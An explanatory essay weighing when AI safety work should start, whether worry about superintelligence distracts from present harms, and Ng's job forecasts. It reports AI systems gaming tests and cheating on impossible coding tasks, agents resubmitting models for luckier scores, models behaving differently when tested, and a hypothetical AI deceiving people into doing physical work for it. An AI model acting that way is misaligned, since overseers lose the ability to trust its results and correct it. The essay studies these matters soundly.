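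Ng's Mars comparison applies to AI in one respect, because people closer to the problem will know far more about it. Computer viruses would have been a better example. Someone trying to prevent them in 1915 would have had nothing to work with, even though viruses were only decades away and turned out to matter. Ng could have argued that AI researchers in 2015 were in the same position.

### Russell's asteroid and other comparisons

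Stuart Russell replied to Ng in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of AI, and in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an essay based on one of its chapters. He argued that the right time to start depends partly on how long the preparations will take, a point Yampolskiy later repeated. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068. Governments would start an emergency project at once, because they couldn't say in advance how long a solution would take.

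The asteroid analogy shows that distance alone is no reason to wait, but not that AI researchers had anything useful to do. Astronomers would know the asteroid's arrival date and path, and engineers would know they had to push it off that path. AI researchers in 2015 had no date and only a vague description of what they were preparing for. In a fairer comparison, astronomers would suspect that something large might arrive in the next few centuries from an unknown direction. The sensible response would be to build telescopes, which would still be useful early work but far smaller than an emergency project.

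Russell also objected that nobody is about to move billions of people to Mars, whereas researchers are trying to build human-level AI. He thought a better analogy was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

Another weakness of Russell's Mars comparison is that it works only for dangers that ordinary trial and error would miss, such as a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop behaving well. Mission planners are unlikely to forget about air, because the first crew would suffocate and the cause would be obvious. AI companies also have reasons to fix obvious faults. Russell himself wrote in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that if a household robot cooked the family cat for dinner, its whole industry would be out of business.

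Dafoe and Russell's third comparison was with climate change. They argued that if we should ignore any risk more than 25 years away, we should ignore climate change too. But carbon dioxide accumulates, so every year of delay makes the climate problem larger, and it is not obvious that a year without AI safety research has a similar effect. The nearest equivalent is that unsafe methods might become entrenched. Rahtz (2017), in *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, attributes to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the argument that once potentially unsafe algorithms are popular enough, it may be difficult to change course. That could happen, although AI researchers have abandoned popular methods quickly when something better came along, as they did when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests.

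In practice the two sides were asking for similar things. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) reproduces a passage that Russell quotes, in which both skeptics and believers want "a couple of bright people" to start on the preliminary work and neither wants panic or a ban on AI research, though they stress different points. Ng's tolerance of committees fits this description quite well. By 2016 the open question was how much early work to do, and of what kind.

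### Which work to do early

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had already tried to answer that question in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project. (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.)

Ord's argument for waiting is that people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may find out afterwards that a different part of the problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. This is close to Ng's second claim, although Ord takes the danger very seriously.

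Ord also gave four reasons why some work is worth more if people do it early:

- Course setting. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction saves more wasted effort than a late one.
- Self-improvement. A person who gets a degree at 25 can use it for longer than a person who gets it at 50.
- Growth. An hour spent recruiting people early on might produce a hundred hours of work later.
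- Serial depth. Some research has to happen in stages, as a builder has to finish one storey before starting the next, and extra people cannot make up for a late start.

He was least sure about serial depth, since the business examples he knew of suggested that starting a couple of years ahead was enough. Overall, he recommended spending the next decade mostly on setting a course, building skills and attracting people, and leaving most of the direct research until later. He still wanted some direct research early, partly to find out whether the risk was credible and partly because other academics would not take an abstract worry seriously.

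One commenter on the essay thought Ord undervalued direct research, arguing that trying things teaches researchers things that planning would not, and that a movement which only talks about doing research will attract people who like to talk about it. Rahtz's view was closer to Ord's. He thought human-level AI was probably a long way off, and wrote that the field's growth over the coming decades mattered more than its size in 2017.

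Ord based his advice on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, he gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. By that estimate, 2026 is halfway between his earlier essay and the arrival of transformative AI, so it is now time to do much of the research he wanted to postpone.

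### What a small chance of early arrival is worth

Ord's 80 per cent range for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that it comes within three years. He compares a government that plans only for late arrival to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also argues that nobody can wait for the uncertainty to go away, because it probably won't until transformative AI is already arriving.

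A simple calculation shows how much an unlikely early arrival can matter. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that dangerous AI arrives before preparations would otherwise be ready. Suppose also that in this case it has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that early safety work would cut this to 9 per cent. The expected number of lives saved is

8,000,000,000 × 0.10 × (0.10 − 0.09) = 8,000,000

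A skeptic might put the chance of early arrival at 0.1 per cent instead. The same work would then save 80,000 expected lives, which is still a lot for a small research field. If the work cost $10 million, the amount Elon Musk gave in 2015, that would be $125 per expected life saved.

This is a reason to think early work is worth something, but the same effort might be worth more later. Ord's figure of a tenth makes it possible to compare the two. Let an hour of research saved for later be worth 1 if there is time to use it, and nothing if AI arrives first. An hour of research now is worth 0.1 if there turns out to be time, and some larger amount *k* if there doesn't. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, working now is better when

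0.1 × (1 − *p*) + *k* × *p* > 1 − *p*

If *p*, the chance that AI arrives early, is 10 per cent, *k* has to be more than 8.1. That is believable, because if AI arrives early, hardly anyone else will have worked on the problem, and the first people to work on a problem usually find the easiest improvements. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, *k* has to be more than about 899, which is much harder to believe. A skeptic who puts *p* that low can therefore accept the figure of 80,000 lives and still favour leaving most of the research for later.

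How many people held that view in 2015 is a separate question. The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given a 10 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2022.

### The objection to small probabilities

Many people distrust any argument that multiplies a small probability by an enormous harm. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a story called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you by magic. However little you believe him, he can always name a reward so large that, by the same multiplication, you should give him the wallet. The reasoning must have gone wrong somewhere, and a skeptic may suspect the same error in the calculation about AI.

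The calculation avoids part of this problem because it counts only people alive today, a number nobody can inflate at will. Its probabilities are also not especially small. With a 0.1 per cent chance of early arrival, the chance that the work prevents the catastrophe is one in 100,000, and a driver who fastens a seat belt for a single trip acts on a much smaller chance.

The objection has more force against arguments that count all the generations that might live in the future. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad studied the arithmetic of such arguments and found that believing existential risk is very high tends to weaken the case for reducing it.

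A simple example shows part of the reason. Suppose humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century. If it survives this one, it can expect to last five centuries on average, counting the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, therefore gains 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries. If the risk is only 1 per cent per century, the average is 100 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.001 × 100, which is also 0.1 centuries. So the higher risk does not make the work more valuable unless there is reason to think the risk will fall sharply after this century. Safety proponents often expect such a fall, but they need to argue for it.

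The most serious weakness in the calculation is the assumed fall in risk from 10 per cent to 9, which nobody has measured. If early work cut the risk only to 9.99 per cent, it would save 800 lives rather than the skeptic's 80,000. If it gave developers false confidence and raised the risk to 11 per cent, 80,000 more people would die. The results of the early research are some evidence of which figure is closest.

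### What the early research produced

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a well-known paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, appeared within two and a half years of Ng's interview. It described five problems that researchers could study in existing systems. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that loses points whenever it sees a mess might switch off its camera.

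Reward hacking turned out to be a real problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time when given coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly. Reward hacking was therefore a good problem for the 2016 paper to raise, though a decade of work has not solved it.

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for teaching a system a goal that nobody can write down. People watched pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and chose the one they preferred. A neural network learned to give each clip a score *R* that predicted these choices, using the rule

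Pr(person prefers A to B) = e^*R*(A) / (e^*R*(A) + e^*R*(B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, for instance, the network predicts that people will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. The system then learned to get high scores. With about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

OpenAI later used this method to train ChatGPT, and other developers have used it on a very large scale. Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2-Chat model, according to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

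Christiano and colleagues tested their method for training AI with human feedback on simulated robots and video games in the same month that Google's researchers introduced the transformer. The method later worked on language models built from transformers. This is good evidence against the premise that safety methods depend on design details nobody can know yet, which a skeptic needs in order to argue that safety research is premature because human-level AI is far off.

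A skeptic can answer that this was ordinary engineering. Companies wanted assistants that did what customers asked, so someone would probably have developed the method without any worry about superintelligence. It also made chatbots much more useful and helped start the recent boom, which a safety proponent may not welcome. Training on human approval teaches a system to produce what people approve of, which is a problem when they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. The method shows that useful work was possible, but its effect on the chance of catastrophe is much less clear.

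Russell's own research produced a theoretical result. In Scientific American he proposed that a machine should try to satisfy human values while remaining unsure what they are, and argued that such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the owner decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average if the owner stops the plan only when it is bad, so the robot does best by leaving the off switch alone.

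The result depends on the owner being sensible, because the robot does better by ignoring an owner who makes the wrong choice more than 40 per cent of the time. It also depends on the robot considering the right possibilities, and Russell admitted there was no working example of a machine that could do this in general. Slate Star Codex gives his example of a person who values paperclips at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A robot can't learn this pattern without considering it, but if it considers every possible pattern, it will never learn anything general. Russell answered a clear question years before anyone had a machine to apply the answer to, but his idea was far from a usable design.

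Other early work failed, according to the people who did it. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports limited progress on the research the institute's leaders had started in 2017 and been most excited about. Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that this research had "largely failed", because neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI was "regrouping" and looking for other plans.

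MIRI described the projects it gave up on as relying much more on hands-on programming than its earlier work had, and it continued some of its older mathematical research after scaling them back. Because those projects were not purely theoretical, MIRI's decision to give them up does not show that theory stalled while experiments succeeded.

Ord's argument about nearsightedness would predict these failures. They also show that an intelligent and motivated group can spend years on this problem and make little progress, which supports a milder version of Ng's view. But the claim that *nothing* useful could be done was wrong by 2017.

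### Whether to wait for automated researchers

By 2026, AI systems had started to do safety research themselves, which was a new reason to wait. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read existing research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip and saw how well it worked before trying again.

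The researchers scored a method on each test by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a model from 40 per cent honest answers to 70 per cent closes half the gap to 100 per cent. The agents had to improve the model's results on three to five tests at once without making it noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten behaviours, their best methods also improved results on a test the agents had not been told about.

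The agents did better than human researchers. Chen and colleagues paid 28 people, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents outperformed the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for the people. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them.

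The paper acknowledges that the comparison was uneven. The people had one attempt each and could not see their results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the people cost $150. Earlier in 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported on the company's *Alignment Science Blog* that agents had also outperformed human researchers on a more open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

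If a machine can soon do the same safety research as a person for a small fraction of the price, that fits Ord's case for waiting very well, because someone who spent 2016 on the research could have done something else and lost little. A skeptic could add that the cheapest way to get safety research is to let AI improve.

One reply is that the agents needed the earlier research. They started from a survey of published methods, and when Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a trial on sycophancy, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 29 per cent to 21. They ran each version only once, so the exact difference means little. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods built on an approach that human researchers had published in 2023. People had also written the tests the agents used to check whether they were succeeding. Without tests for a kind of misbehaviour, the agents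 cannot measure whether they are reducing it, and Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways this kind of automation could go wrong.

The other reply is about work that no test can score. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argued in May 2026 that much of safety research consists of judgements people are bad at checking, such as whether good behaviour in experiments means that a much more capable model will be safe. An agent trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such research. Even on their well-defined tasks, they caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score.

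Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people will combine the evidence. Suppose five studies each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a new model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If copies of the same agent did all five studies and shared a blind spot, the chance could be as high as 1 in 5. A company that assumed independence would release the model with great confidence and might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

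Automated researchers are therefore a good reason to postpone some work, especially the search for training methods that improve scores on existing tests, but not to postpone devising new tests or learning how to check what the agents produce. People need to be able to do that checking by the time companies rely on the agents' conclusions, and training them takes years.

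## Whether concern about future AI distracts from other problems

Even useful safety research might be a mistake if the same people, money and public attention would have done more good elsewhere. Skeptics and other critics disagree about what worry over superintelligence crowds out, and each version of the objection needs a separate reply.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank behind the Luddite Award, said in January 2016 that alarmism distracts people from the enormous benefits AI can offer.

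Andrew Ng thought lost jobs were the neglected problem. When Garling (2015) asked him in *Google Brain’s Co-inventor Tells Why He’s Building Chinese Neural Networks* whether AI was a threat, Ng called the hype about "evil killer robots" an "unnecessary distraction". He wanted governments and businesses to discuss people like America's 3.5 million truck drivers, whose jobs self-driving vehicles might affect. By 2017 he was putting it more strongly, saying at Stanford that people were using the hype to whitewash job displacement (Lynch, 2017). He also complained in TIME's *He Helped Create the ‘Google Brain’* that the hype was distracting governments.

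In 2023 the complaint was mostly about harms AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, misinformation and surveillance. Critics were responding to two open letters from that spring. The Future of Life Institute's letter asked laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months, and the other ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Before the letters, experts interviewed for a 2022 study, *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, had said that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract the public from more pressing issues.

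Many critics of the 2023 letters are not techno-skeptics. Like Timnit Gebru, they could accept that human-level AI is coming soon and still say that the people AI already harms should come first. Ng's complaint depends much more on the danger being distant. He told TIME that it "could be hundreds of years away".

The critics also contradict one another. ITIF thought talk of doomsday would discourage investment in AI, while the *Nature* editorial argued that it encourages investment by making AI seem powerful. Both effects could occur in different places, but only one can be the main effect.

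### What the claim assumes

Every version of the distraction claim has the same three premises: attention is limited, concern about future AI takes some of it away from the neglected problem, and that problem deserves it more.

Attention is certainly limited for any one person or institution. A parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence cannot spend the same morning on facial recognition. But the total attention that AI receives can grow. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that worry about future AI could make people more interested in the effects of AI generally, and that some of this interest might spill over to present harms. (He is a mathematician who works mostly on the safety side. By "AI ethics" he means work on problems such as bias, deepfakes and privacy.)

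Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, eight about present harms and two about future dangers. After a scare about superintelligence, it holds five about future dangers. If the total stays at ten, present harms lose three hearings. If the total rises to fifteen, they gain two, even though their share falls from 80 per cent to 67. In the second case, a critic could accurately cite the falling share, and a safety proponent could accurately cite the rising number.

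To show that concern about future AI takes attention from another problem, a critic needs evidence of how much attention that problem would otherwise have received. Such evidence is hard to get because a single event, such as the release of ChatGPT, can increase interest in everything to do with AI at once.

Which problem deserves more attention depends partly on values, but also on how likely each harm is, how bad it would be, and how much good an extra hour or dollar would do. An extra dollar can do more good on a smaller problem if hardly anyone is working on it.

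### Whether frightening headlines reduce other worries

The best experiments on distraction are by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they recruited 10,800 people online for three studies between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

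Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

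The table gives the average effect of reading the headlines about existential risk.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

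If headlines about extinction distracted people, the last three rows should show clear falls. Only one figure is negative: in Study 2, participants rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, a standard test would still be expected to confirm three or four by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the larger Study 3. The only effects in the table that remained significant were the two increases in the first row and the Study 1 increase in the second. In Study 1, then, reading about extinction made people more convinced that AI could cause immediate harm.

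Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated AI's benefits higher than existential harm on both measures too, which gives little support to ITIF's fear that doomsday stories would make the public forget those benefits.

These experiments are good evidence that a few frightening stories do not make readers care less about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of such coverage, because each participant saw only five headlines. The rating scales also let participants say they were very worried about everything, while a voter or an editor eventually has to choose. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased hiring software, and its readers then never learn about the software. The experiments did not test this effect,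 because participants missed no other news by reading about extinction.

The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of immediate ones, which is strange if they were seriously picturing the end of humanity. They may instead have been reporting how uneasy each item made them feel.

An earlier experiment by Friedrich (2023), which Häggström cites, supports the same conclusion as Hoes and Gilardi's. People who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for dealing with problems in AI ethics.

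### What legislators and funders did

None of this shows how institutions spend their time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, considers Hoes and Gilardi's result evidence that concern about future AI doesn't distract individuals, but says the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

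Before looking at what institutions had done, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote out the distraction argument as premises, since critics had mostly made it in interviews and opinion pieces. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. If it does all this, the argument goes, it distracts from present harms.

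For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk was the cause, and whether it would take attention from present harms. They found little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They also noted that executives dominate policy debates in many industries, including tobacco and energy, whose executives have usually played risks down.

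Their evidence about politicians is more direct. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement, even though it came only months after the two open letters. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that members of the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that these must not distract policymakers, although they did not rule out catastrophe.

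These examples show that legislators kept working on present harms, but not that concern about the future took no time from other work. California's legislators had to pass their bill on catastrophic risk before the governor could veto it, and they could have spent that time on something else. The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, leaving one for democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a global meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, much as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. That may explain the agenda, but the ministers and officials who attended still spent most of their discussion of risks on subjects related to existential risk.

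Funding has not obviously moved away from present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the open letters, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Häggström cites a comparison of several such measures, which suggests that AI ethics gained substantially in attention and resources during 2023. However, foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the August grant might not reflect a change in attitudes that spring.

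Swoboda and colleagues' point about ChatGPT also weakens this evidence. If ChatGPT explains why investment grew alongside fear of extinction, it may also explain why funding for AI ethics grew. Perhaps that funding would have grown faster without the open letters. Häggström concedes that too much else happened in 2023 to draw strong conclusions about cause and effect. Swoboda and colleagues go a little further than the evidence when they call the distraction claims "largely unsupported" and suggest that attention to present harms has not fallen. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause, but they present their evidence openly enough for readers to judge it.

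The evidence rules out the strongest version of the claim, that concern about superintelligence severely set back work on present harms. Such damage should have been visible in 2023, and it was not. A smaller loss, such as a few missed hearings or a delayed bill, could easily have escaped notice.

### Where the two concerns share a remedy

Distraction matters less if the same work helps with both current and future problems with AI. Häggström gives an example from the first weeks of ChatGPT, when users found ways to make it produce racist slurs and instructions for cooking methamphetamine, though OpenAI had tried to prevent both. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote at the time that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by AI had the same problem, because the leading companies did not know how to control their systems. Häggström agrees and wants the two groups to become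 allies.

Some legal measures also address both current harms and possible risks from future AI. In July 2024, according to Swoboda and colleagues, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that the company's agreements with staff restricted them from reporting safety risks. A law that protects such employees helps those who find that a model discriminates against women, as well as those who find that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Requirements to report incidents and admit outside auditors also help with both kinds of problem.

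Present harms can also make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does today could worsen other threats to humanity, even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. A country where people no longer trust any news source, for instance, would probably handle a pandemic badly. Someone concerned only about extinction would therefore still have a reason to work on misinformation.

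Swoboda and colleagues discuss what they call the Argument from Human Frailty, which takes this overlap much further. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, poor judgement and malice, and because we already have good reasons to reduce those failings, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. They reply that people may have to study those scenarios to learn which failings matter most. If a developer releases a system that hides its real behaviour during tests, we can blame the developer for being careless, but we still won't know how to detect the deception.

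### Where they compete

The two concerns only partly overlap. Swoboda and colleagues accept that removing biased and toxic text from a model's training data may be a priority for someone worried about discrimination, while some accounts of existential risk imply that it would do nothing for safety. A laboratory with ten spare engineers would have to decide how many should clean data and how many should test models for deception.

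Lawmakers can face a similar choice. The bill that Newsom vetoed applied to the largest models, which makes sense if the main danger is a system more capable than any that exists today. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive. A program that screens job applicants can be far smaller than a frontier model and still reject thousands of people unfairly. Legislators could pass separate laws for large models and hiring software, but writing both would take time.

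Visible harms may also get more attention than hidden ones. In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results unacceptable. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as evidence that companies care about immediate harms to their brands. But those pictures embarrassed Google in public, whereas an applicant rejected by biased software may never find out why, and no company has to apologise. Such hidden harms are neglected, but they would be even if nobody had ever worried about extinction.

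The public seems to care more about harms that affect their daily lives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reports that warnings about extinction are a poor way to mobilise them, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI. This gives safety proponents a practical reason to talk about present harms instead of drawing attention away from them.

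### Whether the other problem deserves the attention more

Häggström thinks the dispute depends on whether the existential risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, called it a "ghost story". If she is right, even a little attention to it is wasted, and critics would be right to complain without proving that it had displaced any particular hearing or grant on another problem. If the risk is real, telling people to stop discussing it is dangerous.

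He then argues that it is real, mostly for Bostrom's reasons, and adds that recent progress suggests very capable machines may not be far off. A common objection is that robots are still clumsy. He replies that an AI could deceive or persuade people into doing physical work for it. He says critics in AI ethics rarely explain where this argument goes wrong.

Häggström's conclusion that we would be foolish to ignore the risk follows easily enough, but it does not settle how to divide attention between that risk and other problems. Even if a danger is real and enormous, spending the next million dollars on it can be a poor use of the money, for example if it would fund research that Ord would rather leave until later. A critic could accept everything Häggström says about machines and still argue that governments should first enforce the discrimination laws they already have, because they know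 how to do that.

*Big bang, low bar* asks why we can't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. This is a fair reply to the *Nature* headline, which tells people to stop talking about one of them, but a less complete reply to an official with only one vacancy to fill. Häggström finds that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, while safety researchers hardly ever complain about AI ethicists' actual work.

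### How Ng's warning about jobs has aged

Ng's version of the distraction claim is easier to test than the others because he said what would happen if people ignored the warning. In February 2015 he told Splinter that machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation had. At a conference that December he called unemployment "the biggest challenge" (Conn, 2015, *The AI Wars*). Yann LeCun argued at the same event that the world had overcome the job losses of the steam age. Ng and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson disagreed, arguing that technology was now changing much faster. In March 2016 Ng predicted that AI would "replace jobs in the next couple of years" and suggested paying displaced workers to study (Fortune, 2016).

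The conference is a small piece of evidence that worrying about future AI doesn't distract people from other problems. The speakers debated the safety of human-level AI and then the future of work, and nearly all agreed that jobs were a serious problem. Even Ng said he was glad other people were studying the ethics of AI.

By 2026 he was less worried about AI's effect on jobs. In *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse* (The Batch, 8 May 2026), he called stories of mass unemployment "irresponsible and damaging". He expected AI to create far more jobs than it destroyed, "just like earlier waves of technology". He had rejected a similar argument from LeCun in 2015. He hoped that fear of mass unemployment would now fade, as he thought fear of extinction already had.

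The evidence partly supports his new view. American unemployment was 4.3 per cent when he wrote. In January he had estimated that AI could do only 30 to 40 per cent of the work in many jobs, according to Storyboard18's *Davos 2026* (2026), though he accepted that translators, voice actors and call-centre workers faced more disruption. In October he pointed to software engineering, the field AI has affected most, where job postings had risen. NDTV's *Keep Learning New Skills, Jobs Will be There* gives the underlying figures from the research arm of the job site Indeed. American postings for software developers rose by nearly 15 per cent between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings overall fell by 7 per cent.

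But senior roles made up 71 per cent of that increase, so it does little to help graduates looking for a first job. The issue of The Batch that carried Ng's letter also described two studies from 2025. Stanford economists found that employment was declining in jobs that AI may affect, such as software development and customer service, while a Brookings study found that companies investing in AI had hired more workers.

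Layoff announcements are harder to interpret. Infobae's *Hay una guerra de narrativas sobre la IA y el empleo* (2026) reports that American technology companies announced 81,747 job cuts in the first quarter of 2026 and blamed AI and automation for nearly half. Companies have a reason to blame AI, since it sounds better than admitting they hired too many people during the pandemic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called this practice "AI washing". Advertised vacancies and employment surveys are better evidence of AI's effect on jobs.

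If Ng is right in 2026, job losses from AI were a much smaller problem than he thought in 2015, and any distraction of governments by talk of "killer robots" did less damage. His record also shows that people who call a worry a distraction usually have a forecast of their own. Ng was confident that job losses were near and dangerous AI was remote, but mass job losses have not arrived in the decade since.

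He could reply that governments should still have prepared, because displaced workers need help even when total employment doesn't fall. This is reasonable, and his advice about retraining has hardly changed. Safety proponents make a very similar argument about dangerous AI, that preparing for something uncertain can be worthwhile even if it arrives late or never.

Worries about jobs and about superintelligence are also harder to separate than they were in 2015. A self-driving truck could put millions of people out of work without being close to human-level AI, so it made sense then to fear for jobs and dismiss superintelligence. AI that could replace most office workers would be much closer to human level. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in the United States within five years, and he is also among those who warn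 most prominently about the dangers of more advanced AI. Ng doubts there will be mass unemployment because AI "just doesn't work that well yet", which is also the main reason he gave in 2015 for not worrying about superintelligence.

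## Whether worry about AI risk has slowed AI

When ITIF gave its Luddite Award in January 2016, it said that panic about AI was a distraction and might also hold back AI itself by discouraging "more robust public and private investment". Its president, Robert Atkinson, argued that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public, who then give less support to research, development and adoption.

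ITIF put ten nominees to a month-long public vote, which the AI alarmists won with 27 per cent. The others included campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, opponents of genetically modified food, and the state of Wyoming, for "outlawing citizen science". ITIF (2015) treated all ten as part of one movement, which it said had begun by smashing looms and now did harm through bad ideas.

Atkinson was more careful than the award suggests. He said neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and noted the irony that hardly anyone had invested as much in AI research as Musk. In June 2015 he had debated the subject with Stuart Russell, Nate Soares of MIRI and two university computer scientists, Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin. According to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, the panellists' estimates for the arrival of superhuman machines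 ranged from 5 to 150 years away, yet they generally agreed that researchers should consider work on making machines perform as designed. Veloso wanted more funding for that work. Atkinson agreed that people should already be working on safety precautions, but he objected to harping on the threats, which he thought could dry up research funds or cause a backlash that stopped progress.

On this account, the damage comes from frightening talk, such as Musk's speeches. Quiet research on off switches doesn't slow AI, and Musk's $10 million for safety research wasn't a problem either.

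### How worry could slow research

Worry could slow AI in at least four ways:

- Investors and research agencies might fund less AI, because they fear it or because they expect the public to turn against it.
- Laboratories might move money and staff from making their systems more capable to keeping them under control.
- The public might refuse to use AI, or fight the construction of data centres.
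- Governments might ban some research, or make it slow and expensive.

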